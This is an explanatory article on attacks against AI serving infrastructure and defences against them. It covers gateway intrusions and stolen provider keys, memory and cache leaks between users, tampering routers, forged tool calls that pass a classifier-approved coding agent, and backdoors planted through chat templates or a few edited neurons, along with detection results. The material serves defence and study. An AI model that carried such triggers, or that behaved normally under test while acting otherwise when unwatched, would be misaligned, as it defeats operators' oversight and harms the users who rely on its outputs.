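To keep their access, the attackers added a login key to a service account, which is meant for a program rather than a person. They created scheduled tasks, ran relays from hidden files, gave their services names similar to Linux's own, and set up loops that relaunched their programs. They also marked files as immutable, so even an administrator couldn't delete them without first removing the mark. Control of the gateway would have let them alter answers too, but Microsoft doesn't report that they tried.

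### A trap for new keys in RAGFlow

Microsoft has high confidence that the RAGFlow attackers got in through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw, if any, let them run code. It names four published flaws as possibilities, plus a weakness in account access that might have helped. The relevant functions all run inside the same RAGFlow process, so records of each process's activity couldn't show which function was involved.

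The first trace was a request from RAGFlow to an address the attackers had supplied, which reached a callback service of the kind professional testers use. No new program started on the server then, but several days later the attackers ran code in RAGFlow.

The attackers' code found RAGFlow's installation folder and put a hidden file in it. It then altered a start-up file so that RAGFlow would load the hidden file whenever the service started. Its last step was to write a marker file showing that the installation had finished. The hidden code attached itself to the function that saves settings for model providers. When someone entered a new provider key, it copied the key, the provider's name and web address, and the model's name, and sent them out. RAGFlow then saved the settings as usual. If the theft failed, the code suppressed the error, so the person entering the key had no reason to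 suspect anything.

This makes the usual response to stolen keys dangerous. If an administrator cancels a leaked provider key and enters a new one in RAGFlow, the attackers have the replacement moments later, and changing it again gives them another. Keys stored in RAGFlow before the attack wouldn't have passed through the altered function, but attackers who could run code there may have had other ways to read them.

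The altered start-up file survived a restart as long as the container kept its changed files. Starting a new container from the original image would normally discard the changes, unless the files were in storage that the new container reused. The attackers also planted a login key inside the container, but how useful it was depended on how the container was set up.

In its summary, Microsoft describes mining as common to all three intrusions, but in its account of this case it reports finding no miner. An attacker who wanted provider keys had good reason to avoid mining, because a suddenly overloaded server attracts attention.

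### From a Kestra workflow to other containers

The entry route in the Kestra case is not fully certain. In its main account, Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers probably exploited CVE-2026-49869. In its summary table, it says only that they probably exploited the exposed Kestra service and that this flaw is relevant context. The table's more cautious wording is safer to rely on.

Kestra's login check exempted one public page but identified it only by the end of the web address, so requests for some protected functions could also skip the check. LiteLLM's login check had also misidentified which function a request would reach, but the consequences were worse for Kestra because it runs commands as part of its ordinary work. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-49869* (2026), someone who hadn't logged in could create a workflow and run code with full administrator rights inside the container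 that carries out the tasks. OSV's *CVE-2026-49869* (2026) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0 and dates its publication to June 26. Versions 1.0.45 and 1.3.21 fix the flaw.

The attackers ran two command-line sessions through Kestra, close together. The first did little more than start up. In the second, they used the Docker socket, which programs use to give Docker instructions. Somebody had made it available inside the Kestra container, perhaps so that workflows could start their own containers. Through it, the attackers listed the other containers on the machine and read their environment variables, which can include cloud keys and database passwords. The flaw in Kestra therefore exposed other programs' secrets, even if those programs had no flaws themselves.

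Microsoft describes the attackers only reading from the other containers. But anyone who can send commands to Docker can usually start a new container with access to all the machine's files, so operators should treat access to the Docker socket as equivalent to administrator access. Most workflows don't need socket access.

The attackers then downloaded a miner, renamed it and left it running in the background. Later they used a workflow to fetch a script, run it without saving it as a file, and store what it collected in Kestra's data storage.

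### Signals and where to find them

The most useful record for detecting break-ins in these cases was a log of program starts, which lists each new program, the program that started it and the command used. Linux doesn't normally keep a complete one, so the operator has to switch on its audit system or install a security product.

| Signal | Where it appears | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
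| Gateway starts a shell or a download tool | Log of program starts | A local MCP tool |
| A command reads the gateway's environment variables | Log of program starts | An administrator fixing a fault |
| A script copies the whole virtual-key table | Log of program starts, database audit log | A backup |
| RAGFlow contacts a callback service | DNS and firewall logs | An authorised security test |
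| An application start-up file changes | File monitoring | An upgrade |
| A workflow reads other containers' settings | Log of program starts, Kestra's task history | A workflow that manages containers |
| Processor settings change and the server contacts a mining pool | Log of program starts, firewall log | Performance testing, for the settings only |
| A new login key, scheduled task or immutable file appears | File monitoring, log of program starts | A new administrator |

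The same activity can be routine on one server and suspicious on another. A shell started by a LiteLLM gateway deserves attention, although a gateway that runs local MCP tools will start some programs every day. Kestra workflows start shells all the time, so an alert for each one would be useless. Microsoft recommends looking for combinations, such as a gateway starting a command that reads secrets and then contacting an unfamiliar address. It calls the gateway starting such programs the earliest valuable signal in the LiteLLM case. But the attackers began stealing keys as soon as they could run commands, so an alert at that point mainly helps the company cancel the keys before anyone uses them.

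The RAGFlow attack gave more warning, because the callback came several days before the attackers ran code. A company that checked its DNS logs daily would have had time to take the server offline. RAGFlow server owners probably see many callbacks from scanners that never return, so fully investigating each one is hard. But an answered callback is more serious than an ordinary scan because it shows that an outsider can make the server follow instructions.

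Monitoring which programs start other programs can miss an attack, although Wiz argues that it catches exploitation however the attacker gets in. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes an attack it would miss. Between April 7 and June 1, 2026, Zenity's honeypots recorded 2,721 requests from 21 addresses, nearly all of them to a LiteLLM function that tests the connection to a model provider. The requests named a server that belonged to the attackers and, in place of a provider key, the environment variable that holds the gateway's master key. In a laboratory test, an unpatched gateway replaced the variable's name with its value and sent the key to the attackers' chosen server, without starting a shell or any other program.

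The attack worked only if the gateway had no master key or still used the published example, so the attackers would rarely have learned anything new by requesting the master key. The same method could have obtained much more valuable provider keys from other environment variables. Zenity Labs found that version 1.83.14 refuses such requests. On an older gateway, an attack would have left outside requests to an administrator function in the web request log and a connection to an unknown server in the firewall log.

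Operators can also detect the two-flaw chain in request logs. Horizon3.ai suggests looking for unusual Host headers and for requests to LiteLLM's tool-testing functions. But common web log formats omit the Host header, so an operator may have to start logging it before an attack to have that evidence.

Outbound monitoring can miss stolen data that leaves in a reply to the attacker's request. On Wiz's honeypots, attackers had LiteLLM return the output of their commands in the description of a fake tool. The Kestra attackers could presumably have collected their results by reading Kestra's storage through the interface they had already broken into. A firewall that limits new outgoing connections wouldn't block either method.

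Monitoring GPU load would have done little to detect these intrusions. The miners used a method designed for CPUs, and servers like these often have no GPU. On an inference server, a busy GPU usually means that people are using the model, and in the Ray attacks, miners kept GPUs busy without appearing on the cluster's dashboard. CPU load is a better clue on a gateway, which spends most of its time waiting for providers to answer. But an alarm based on CPU load would have missed the RAGFlow intrusion, and in the LiteLLM case it would have gone off after the attackers had taken the first keys.

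Known-file lists can also miss malicious programs, such as one from the LiteLLM attacks that was absent from VirusTotal, a widely used service that checks files with many antivirus products. Attackers can also delete or edit logs on a machine they control, so operators should continuously copy the logs to a separate system that the gateway's accounts can't change.

### Removing the intruder

Upgrading the compromised LiteLLM gateway to version 1.84.0 the next morning would have fixed both flaws, and a vulnerability scanner would have reported the gateway as safe. But the attackers could still have logged in to the service account with their key, their scheduled tasks would still have run, and the stolen provider keys would have worked from any computer.

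In its June 8 listing, CISA told agencies to apply the maker's fix or stop using the product. Two days later, it recognised in a new directive that a fix may come too late. For the most urgent flaws, agencies must also carry out "forensic triage", a search for signs of a break-in, CyberScoop reports. CISA set a three-day deadline for the Kestra flaw when it listed the flaw on September 2, according to *CVE-2026-49869* on the Czech security site viry.cz.

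An operator who finds an intruder should disconnect the machine from the network without shutting it down, save its memory and logs, and cancel the exposed keys. The operator should then rebuild the machine rather than clean it by hand. Cleaning is quicker, but the LiteLLM attackers left login keys, scheduled tasks, disguised services, hidden relays and files that resist deletion, and an investigator who finds some of these can't know whether others remain.

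A rebuild starts from a clean image with fixed versions of both LiteLLM and Starlette. A backup made after the break-in could restore the attackers' changes, and a new image's source is worth checking because of the poisoned LiteLLM packages in March. If the attackers could reach the host machine, the operator has to rebuild that as well. In the Kestra case, access to the Docker socket means nothing else on that machine can be trusted, so the other containers need replacing too.

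New keys should go only to the rebuilt server. On the old RAGFlow server, the attackers' code would have captured each replacement as someone typed it in. Cancelling the old keys immediately and issuing new ones after the rebuild causes an outage in between, but it avoids leaving the attackers with working keys or giving them new ones.

Operators have more credentials to replace than they might expect. For the LiteLLM gateway, these include every provider key, the master key, the virtual keys, the database login and the administrators' passwords. For Kestra, they include any credentials in the other containers' environment variables. LiteLLM's notice on the bypass advises operators to replace keys created while the gateway was exposed. This covers keys an intruder may have made, but not older keys an intruder could have copied if the gateway also had the command flaw.

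Microsoft recommends giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit, and storing provider keys in a managed secret store instead of environment variables. Spending limits reduce what a thief can do with a virtual key. A secret store is only a partial defence, since an intruder with the gateway's rights can often request the same secrets. But it can record those requests, and it makes it easier to replace all the secrets at once.

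The operator also needs to compare files and settings with known good copies. Comparing RAGFlow's program files with those in the official image would have exposed both the altered start-up file and the hidden one. The operator can't use the image to check settings in a database, which the rebuilt server will probably reuse, and needs to compare those with a backup from before the break-in or a written list of approved users, keys and model addresses. One request that Zenity Labs recorded was an attempt to save a model entry with a changed address. The address pointed back to the gateway's own machine, so this was probably a test, but an entry like it would survive a rebuild that kept the database.

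LiteLLM suggests reviewing the gateway's audit log for unexpected changes to keys, users and settings. This is a good first step, but the log covers only changes made through the management functions. Attackers who have the database login may be able to edit the tables directly, and only a comparison of the tables themselves would reveal those edits.

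## Ollama and vLLM: reading other users' conversations

A company can't undo the exposure of a conversation the way it can cancel a stolen key. Intruders who control a gateway, as in the LiteLLM case, can read prompts as they pass through. A server that runs its own model holds conversations in three more places: the program's ordinary memory, which contains the text itself; the KV cache, which contains numbers computed from the text; and logs and databases on disk, which sometimes keep the text for years.

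### A model file that returned the server's memory

Ollama lets users create a model from a file they upload, and can quantize it, storing the weights with fewer bits to save space. A GGUF file lists the position and size of each tensor it contains. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), Ollama versions before 0.17.1 didn't check these values against the file's actual length.

An attacker could therefore upload a small file labelled as holding a large tensor. Ollama put the data in a buffer, a block of memory set aside for it, and during quantization read past the end of the buffer until it reached the stated size. This copied data from the neighbouring memory into the new model file. The attacker then had Ollama upload that file to the attacker's own server, using the feature people use to publish models, and none of these steps required a login.

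Cyera found the flaw, and its advisory, *Bleeding Llama* (2026), lists user messages, system prompts and the keys in environment variables among the data at risk. Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* describes everything the server has processed since its last restart as exposed. That is an upper limit, because a running program keeps overwriting old memory, and the attacker gets only what happens to lie beyond the buffer.

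Ollama released the fix in version 0.17.1 on February 25, 2026, but the CVE record didn't appear until May 4, 68 days later. The website Borecraft cites Echo, the company that assigned the CVE number, as saying the release notes didn't mark the version as a security update. Operators who upgrade only for security fixes therefore had no reason to install it. Meanwhile, anyone following Ollama's public code could have noticed a change labelled "ensure tensor size is valid".

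No confirmed attack is publicly known, but the evidence is limited. CISA's entry in the CVE record lists exploitation as "none", but CISA made that assessment 70 minutes after the record was published. Action1's *CVE-2026-7482* also reports no verified exploitation and no public attack code. Cyera calls the flaw "immediately and broadly exploitable" and tells owners of exposed servers to assume that their secrets may be compromised, but it is describing how easy the attack is, not reporting that one has happened. Rapid7's November scan of open Ollama servers can't confirm or rule out attacks, because a suspicious model name doesn't show whether the model's file contained leaked memory.

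The number of servers at risk is also unclear. Cyera puts the number of Ollama servers on the internet at about 300,000. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026), a study of models run on people's own machines, counted 32,723 on July 4. Neither figure shows how many ran a vulnerable version. Cyera says Ollama accepts connections from other machines by default, but according to the CVE record, it accepts them only from the machine it runs on. Ollama's standard Docker setup, which opens the port, may explain the conflicting accounts of the default.

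Operators who couldn't upgrade could require a login to create or publish models. Restricting the server's outbound connections would also have stopped the published attack, which needs Ollama to send the finished file to the attacker.

### What stays in memory after an answer

The Ollama flaw matters more the longer old conversations stay in memory. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on llama.cpp by putting a random code in each prompt, waiting for the answer, then searching a copy of the server program's memory for the code. A single prompt left 13 or 14 readable copies. After 12 simulated users took turns on one server, the researchers could recover text from 11 of them.

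The server makes these copies during ordinary processing. It unpacks the request, inserts the prompt into a chat template and builds further versions of the prompt before the model runs. When the server is finished with a version, it marks the memory as free but doesn't erase it, so the text stays there until something else overwrites it.

Ibrahim and colleagues then altered llama.cpp to erase some of these copies and clear the KV cache. This cut the number of copies from 110 to 78 and the amount of recovered text by 69%, but they could still recover some text from the same number of users. Clearing the cache changed response times by less than 0.6%. The hard part is finding every copy, because one missed copy is enough to expose a user.

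Moving part of the model's work to a GPU didn't solve the problem, because the CPU still prepares the prompt. In that test, the codes remained in ordinary memory after later requests and after the server had been idle for ten seconds. The researchers found none after stopping the server program, so a restart helps.

These tests assumed an attacker who could read all of the program's memory, such as another program running under the same user account. A flaw like Ollama's returns only part of it. Ollama's faulty code is also written in Go, which manages memory differently from llama.cpp's C++, so the exact counts don't apply to Ollama. But the tests make Cyera's warning about earlier users' messages more credible.

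The same study made more than 12 million automated attempts over 24 hours to find malformed GGUF files that could crash llama.cpp or get past its checks, and found none. This doesn't contradict Cyera's finding, which concerned Ollama's own code for reading files. The study used Ollama for other tests, but in version 0.20.5, which already had the fix. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that a day of testing covers only a fraction of the files an attacker could make.

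### Answering Bob with Alice's cache

vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. Shi and colleagues attacked this table. They first ran their own code inside vLLM through CVE-2025-24357, a flaw in how it loaded weight files, which they say affected versions before 0.8.0. In a real attack, the operator would have to load a malicious model file.

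The code replaced the function that looks up a request's blocks, so that every lookup returned the first request's blocks. Two simulated users then sent greetings at the same time, one as Alice and the other as Bob. The model computed both answers from Alice's cache, and both began "Hello, Alice!"

This small demonstration used one name and two short prompts. An attacker who can run code inside vLLM can also read prompts without using the cache, but the cache method is harder to spot because the stolen information leaves in an ordinary chat answer. Someone with a normal account could collect it without opening a new connection, so egress control wouldn't help. The test applied the method to every request, which would soon produce complaints from users who got answers to other people's questions, so a careful attacker would apply it only to their own requests.

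Shi and colleagues designed their defence, GIFT, for the case where an intruder already controls vLLM. The user's device splits the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that user's own key. vLLM schedules the work but cannot read the text. Only a small separate program, the monitor, controls the GPUs. It decrypts each prompt just before computation, records which user owns each part of GPU memory, and encrypts the answer with the owner's key.

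If vLLM requested Alice's blocks while answering Bob, the monitor would detect two owners in one calculation and not run it. If vLLM labelled Alice's prompt as Bob's, the monitor would use Bob's key and decryption would fail. Shi and colleagues base this on an analysis of the design and don't describe repeating their attack against it.

In the researchers' tests on a server with eight GPUs, GIFT reduced vLLM's throughput, the amount of work it completes in a given time, by up to 4.1%. Earlier methods of tracking data inside a GPU slowed programs by a factor of 2.5 to 5.7. GIFT causes less slowdown because the GPU programs that run language models are few and predictable, so the researchers could work out in advance how each one moves data. The monitor also does its checks while the GPU is busy with earlier work.

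A second version also hides the data from the company that owns the server. It uses confidential computing, hardware features in some processors and GPUs that stop even the machine's administrator from reading protected data. This version reduced throughput by up to 6.7% in normal use and by up to 10.7% with speculative decoding, a technique for generating several tokens at once. Most of the 10.7% loss came from NVIDIA's encrypted link between processor and GPU. GIFT reduced throughput by at most 2.1% compared with a server that already used the link.

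An overhead of a few percent seems acceptable for medical or legal work, but there are practical obstacles. Users need software that encrypts prompts on their own devices, which an ordinary chat page doesn't do. The serving program must work without reading the text, so a company that filters prompts there would have to move the filter into the monitor. Developers also have to write some rules by hand for each new kind of GPU program, and GIFT doesn't check whether answers are correct.

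### Caches that users share

Some leaks between users don't require an intruder to control the server. Many servers use prefix caching. When a new prompt starts with text the server has already processed, the server reuses the cached result and answers sooner. A customer can therefore test a guess about how somebody else's prompt began by sending it and timing the reply.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested this with four models on llama.cpp. The first token arrived after 20 to 318 milliseconds on average when the opening was in the cache, and after 786 to 2,998 milliseconds when it wasn't. The two sets of times didn't overlap for any model, even over a real long-distance connection. In simulations, the difference remained clear until network delays became very irregular.

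An attacker can use timing to confirm a guess, but not to read unknown text directly. This works best on predictable prompts, such as a standard form with one name filled in. For example, a customer of a shared legal service might check whether anyone had submitted a particular contract. Shi and colleagues leave timing attacks out of their analysis, but GIFT's rule that each piece of cached data has one owner should prevent users from sharing cached data, though the operator would lose the time that sharing saves.

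llama.cpp had a more direct leak. An optional feature saves the state of a conversation to disk so that the server can resume it later. Ibrahim and colleagues gave two simulated customers different access keys. The server checked that each key was valid but not whose conversation the customer was asking for, and the second customer could restore the first one's conversation in all 200 trials.

They then asked the model to continue the restored conversation, and it repeated the first customer's secret in 126 of the 200 trials. Gemma and Qwen revealed the secret every time, Nemotron half the time and Phi-4 once in 50 trials. Phi-4's low rate is poor protection, since the second customer already has the conversation loaded and can keep asking. Operators who don't use the feature aren't exposed to this attack.

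LMCache may have had a similar problem. On October 6, 2026, a GitHub user filed reports alleging that outsiders could read different customers' cached data without logging in. When The Hacker News covered the reports the next day, the only evidence was that user's demonstrations, and the maintainers had not confirmed them. Anyone who shares an LMCache server between customers has reason to check the reports, but they don't establish that anyone's data leaked.

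### Logs and databases

An intruder can read users' conversations without understanding GPUs or memory if the database that stores them is exposed. In January 2025, Wiz found that a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was open to the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat messages in plain text and secret keys, and anyone who connected could run their own database commands. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz reported the problem, but it is not publicly known whether anyone else had already copied the data.

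The exposed database held logs of DeepSeek's internal systems. Copies of chats in logs are easy to overlook, because a company may carefully protect its chat history database while its engineers send the same text to a less protected logging system.

Later that year, people found ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results, as Shi and colleagues mention. Users had made the conversations public through a sharing feature, so nobody had to break into a server. Many users probably didn't realise that search engines would list what they shared.

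People often run models on their own computers to avoid such leaks. Ibrahim and colleagues checked two popular programs, LM Studio and Ollama, and found no sign that either sent prompts to an outside service. But the copy of LM Studio they tested had a setting for logging sensitive data switched on, which saved prompts to a plain-text file that the researchers could still read days later. After they turned the setting off and restarted the program, they found no new copies. Ollama left no prompt text in the files they searched.

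Other programs running under the same user account could read LM Studio's log, and an automatic backup might copy it elsewhere. A lawyer who chose a local model to keep client documents confidential would want to know about that setting.

### Protecting conversations

Deleting conversations sooner reduces what a thief can take. Suppose the insurance company's staff have 2,000 conversations a day. With a 30-day limit on storage, someone who copies the database gets about 60,000. Without a limit, the database would hold nearly 1.5 million after two years. The limit also has to cover logs, backups and the gateway's cached answers. The insurer may have to keep a claimant's letter for legal reasons, but it can store the letter in the claims system and still delete the chat about it.

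Encrypting the disk would not have protected DeepSeek's database, because a database decrypts its contents before answering a query. Encrypting each customer's conversations with a separate key gives better protection if the keys are stored on another system, because a thief who takes only the database can't read the conversations. An intruder inside the web interface could still request keys, since the interface needs them to display old chats. But the key system can record each request and block an account that requests thousands. Deleting a customer's key also makes that customer's conversations unreadable in old backups.

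vLLM can also keep customers' caches apart. An application can attach a value called a salt to each request, and only requests with the same salt share cached text. If each customer has a different, secret salt, the timing test no longer works across customers, but the server has to process common text, such as a long system prompt, once per customer. The Hacker News reports that before version 0.30.0, released on September 22, 2026, a malformed salt could crash vLLM if it used LMCache's separate cache server.

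Even with separate caches, text from different customers is left in the same ordinary memory. Keeping it apart requires a separate server program for each customer, with its own copy of the weights. This is affordable for a small model, but only a few customers would pay for it with an 810-gigabyte model. Restarting shared servers every night is cheaper and limits the leftover text to about a day's worth.

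It also helps to keep secrets out of prompts. System prompts should never contain passwords, and employees can learn not to paste them. Software agents are harder to control. Cyera warns that when developers connect a tool such as Claude Code to Ollama, the prompts include file contents and the output of other tools, so a key can end up in a prompt without anyone typing it. A filter can replace text that looks like a key before it reaches the model, but it will miss keys in unusual formats and won't remove other sensitive text, such as a claimant's medical history.

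Logs can usually omit the text of conversations, because the time, account, model and length of each request are enough for billing and most troubleshooting. If the company keeps those details for longer than the conversations, it can also work out after a break-in whose requests were on the server at the time and warn those users.

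## Altering what a deployed model says

Someone who can read conversations on a server can often change them too. An intruder in the insurance company's chat assistant could rewrite a summary at the gateway before it reaches the employee. They could change the serving settings to add a line to the system prompt, route requests to a different model or turn off a filter. They could also edit the weights so that the model gives a false answer whenever a certain phrase appears in a claimant's letter.

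Rebuilding the gateway from a clean image removes tampering in the gateway, but not edits to the model's weights. Those are loaded again whenever a server reads the weight file, and they spread to every machine that copies it.

### A command the model never chose

Altered text is most dangerous when a program acts on it. A coding agent such as Claude Code sends a developer's request to a model, and the model can reply with a tool call, a structured instruction to run a command or edit a file. The agent carries out the instruction on the developer's computer without being able to check that it came from the model.

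Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, published in June 2026, describes how an ordinary user of a LiteLLM gateway could take it over through three flaws and forge such tool calls. LiteLLM lets users create their own keys and limit each key to certain functions. The first flaw, CVE-2026-47101, let users list functions that their role didn't allow, and the gateway treated the list as permission. This gave them access to a function for editing their own account, and the second flaw, CVE-2026-47102, let them use it to make themselves administrators. Administrators can write their own filters, and the third flaw, CVE-2026-40217, let a filter's code escape its restrictions and run anything on the gateway. Obsidian Security scores the chain of flaws at 9.9.

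The researchers reported the flaws on February 19, 2026. LiteLLM's developers merged a first patch five days later but did not release the full set of fixes until version 1.83.14 on April 25. Servers running version 1.83.7, which fixed the tool-testing flaw, were still exposed to the second flaw in this chain.

In the demonstration, a developer used Claude Code through the compromised gateway, in a mode where a classifier, rather than the developer, approves each command. When the developer typed "hello", the gateway replaced the model's reply with a tool call. Claude Code ran it, which gave the researchers a command line on the developer's machine. An attacker who controls the gateway can also alter safety checks that pass through it, so those checks offer little protection.

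A better-trained model would not have prevented this attack, because the agent would receive the forged command even if the model refused every malicious instruction it saw. Prompt injection, by contrast, works only if the model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document.

The researchers altered the traffic with callbacks, a built-in LiteLLM feature that lets operators run extra code on each request and answer. Upgrading fixes the three flaws, but callbacks remain because operators need them. The August 2026 post *LLM Heist* shows that someone in this position can abuse even a fully patched gateway through its documented features. Obsidian Security found that in version 1.88.0 administrators could still run code on the gateway through its MCP tools, and calls this a trade-off rather than a bug.

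Operators should therefore treat access to a LiteLLM administrator account as control of the whole machine. On the 294 exposed gateways where Wiz found that the example administrator key worked, an attacker wouldn't need a chain of flaws. Operators should also check the configuration file for callbacks, because callbacks loaded from it don't appear in LiteLLM's administration pages.

The researchers demonstrated this on their own equipment. The intruders in Microsoft's LiteLLM case and the visitors to Zenity Labs' honeypots sought keys instead. A stolen key is useful immediately, while a forged tool call is useful only if somebody's agent is using the gateway. That limitation may deter attackers less as more companies run agents.

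### Routers that tampered on purpose

Researchers have observed altered answers outside the laboratory, on services that customers had chosen to use. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 routers. A router does much the same job as a company's AI gateway, but a stranger may run it. The team, which included researchers from the University of California, Santa Barbara, bought access to 28 routers from Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free routers from public communities.

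One paid router and eight free ones inserted malicious code into answers. Two routers used triggers to avoid detection. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted, and one used a planted private key to take cryptocurrency. A follow-up paper, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), counts 18 routers that abused credentials, presumably by adding the 17 to the one that took cryptocurrency.

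The study's cases involved malicious intermediaries rather than hacked servers, so they don't show how often intruders alter answers on a company's own gateway, but they do show that some people find altering answers worthwhile.

*The Cost of Proxies* (2026), a commentary on the study, points out that the sample also came from the part of the market where one would most expect trouble. The rate of about 2% is therefore weak evidence about established companies, and one bad router out of 28 is too few to estimate a rate for paid services. The credential figures are also uncertain because a router may forward requests to a second router, and either could have leaked the planted credentials. The inserted code is firmer evidence because the researchers received it, although it too could have come from further along the chain.

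According to the same commentary, some routers acted maliciously only after the first 50 calls. Others did so only when an agent was running commands without asking for approval, or only on projects written in Rust or Go. A company that tested such a router with 30 harmless requests would have found nothing wrong.

Liu and colleagues also set up weakly secured routers as decoys. Other people's traffic soon passed through them, 2 billion tokens in all. It included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and those sessions exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of them, the agent was running commands without asking for approval. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* notes that a customer chooses only the first router in the chain. Even if that router's operator is honest, the router can forward requests to a server that somebody else controls.

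The researchers tested three defences that a customer could install. Fixed rules for risky commands blocked every sample of inserted code, with a false alarm rate of 1%, but an attacker who used an approved website got past them every time. A filter for unusual commands caught 89% of the plain samples and about half of the evasive ones, but it also flagged 6.7% of harmless commands. For a team whose agents run 500 commands a day, that would mean more than 30 false alarms daily. The third defence, a permanent log of every tool call, does not stop an attack but lets an investigator see afterwards what the agent received.

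### Proving where an answer came from

Liu and colleagues favour having the model provider digitally sign its answers. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, but anyone can check it. The agent would reject any tool call without a valid signature. The study found no major provider that offered this.

A signature would have exposed both Obsidian Security's forged command and the tampering routers. The signature would have to cover the request as well as the answer, or a router could return a genuine answer to a different question. Gateways that translate answers into another format would also have to pass on the original, because translation breaks the signature. A signature can't reveal tampering that happens before signing, such as an intruder's changes to the weights or system prompt on the provider's server.

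A company can also try to make the router itself trustworthy. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a router that handles readable text only inside an enclave, an area of a processor protected by confidential computing. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks a hardware-signed statement of which program is running in the enclave. The rest of the router still handles accounts and billing, but can't read the conversation.

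In the researchers' tests, AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack from the router study and added about six milliseconds to each request. The trusted part is only 851 lines of code, which makes it practical to inspect. Inspection is necessary because the hardware confirms which program is running but not whether it is harmless. In a small trial, two coding agents looked for ten faults that the researchers had planted in the code. One found eight and the other found all ten.

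AEGIS assumes that the provider and the hardware are trustworthy, and it doesn't hide the length or timing of messages. It also passes text through unchanged. A company that wants its gateway to translate requests or filter answers would have to put that code inside the enclave too, so there would be much more than 851 lines to check.

### Changing the settings

An intruder who can edit the serving settings can change a model's answers without intercepting any traffic. They could add a sentence to the insurer's system prompt instructing the model to describe water damage claims as doubtful. The model would follow the instruction, and every connection and signature downstream would look normal. The intruder could also change a routing entry to send the same requests to a weaker model, or to a server where the intruder writes the answers.

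The chat template, one of the settings stored in the model file, was the route into SGLang for hidden Python code. It can also alter answers without running any forbidden code. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the templates in GGUF files. When a chosen phrase appeared in the user's message, the template inserted a hidden instruction ahead of the operator's system prompt. Otherwise the template worked as before.

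The researchers, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, tried this on 18 models and four inference engines. With the trigger phrase present, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, the models included a web address of the attacker's choice more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, their performance did not measurably change. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automatic security scans. Running templates in Jinja2's restricted mode doesn't help, because the added lines use only ordinary features.

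Comparing the template with the one from the model's original maker would expose the change. Fogel and colleagues counted about 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 but only 3,130 different templates, so it seems feasible for a hosting site to review each one.

For other settings, a company can require a second employee to approve each change. The settings are kept in a file with a recorded history, and the server loads only the approved version. This stops someone with a single stolen account from quietly redirecting traffic. It works less well if the second employee approves changes they don't understand, which is a real risk when the change is ten lines in a template of several hundred.

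An intruder with the gateway's database login may also be able to change settings without approval. A separate machine should therefore regularly compare the settings in use with the approved ones and raise an alarm when they differ.

### Editing the weights

An intruder who can write to the storage that holds the weights can replace the file with another model, which the server will load at its next restart. vLLM can also update the weights of a running server, through a function that its access key often doesn't cover. Users may notice a completely different model because it writes differently. A backdoor is much harder to notice because the model behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input, then does what the attacker chose.

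Attackers usually create backdoors by training a model on poisoned examples, but they can also edit its weights directly. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) did this by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small units that make up much of a model. A neuron's input weights determine how strongly it responds to the text so far, and its output weights determine which next tokens it makes more likely. Its effect is its response multiplied by its output weights, so a neuron with a response near zero has almost no effect. Large models contain many of these dormant neurons.

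The Microsoft researchers rewrote a few dormant neurons in the model's last layer to respond only after a trigger. Each neuron then pushes the model to produce one token of a chosen command, so a seven-token command needs about seven neurons. The trigger can be an ordinary string, such as the name of a company or server. The command can be short because it only has to fetch a longer program from elsewhere. The harm depends on what the agent has permission to do.

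In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for command-line work, the team changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons, using 23 recorded sessions to fit the edit. The model then predicted the full test command in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger, and in none without it. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to control, with a success rate of 51% using 23 sessions and 84% using 2,393. Success also depended on the exact format an agent expects, ranging from 26% to 75% across three agents in a separate test. These figures measure predictions at points in saved sessions, so they don't show how often a complete attack would succeed.

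Zeng and colleagues call the backdoor invisible to benchmarks, and their results mostly support that. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and each of two edited versions completed 37. Each model attempted each task once, so a difference of four could easily be chance. An operator with only the edited model would see an ordinary score.

Other researchers have made edits that disturb a model's ordinary outputs even less, though for simpler effects. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.8 billion weights (about 0.0002%) to make the model produce a short marker word. The edit took five and a half minutes. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. The same approach noticeably disturbed GPT-2, a much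 smaller model, so an attacker can't count on every edit leaving ordinary outputs unchanged.

Planting a backdoor no longer requires much expertise either. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), an inexpensive language model worked out the edits from a plain-text description in 16.5 minutes on one consumer GPU, for $1.74. The targets were small models with up to three billion weights. An AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, also came up with the main idea behind the Microsoft attack.

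Zeng and colleagues recount that in 2023 the company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B so that it stated a particular falsehood, released it on Hugging Face, and showed that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks. This was a proof of concept and involved no server break-in. The Microsoft papers likewise describe models that the researchers edited themselves. The number of reported attacks would be a poor guide to how often this happens, because users don't notice a good backdoor.

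### Searching the file for a backdoor

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether their edits could be detected. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with up to two hours to examine it and no original for comparison. They also built a statistical detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights.

| Method | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged |
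|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% |
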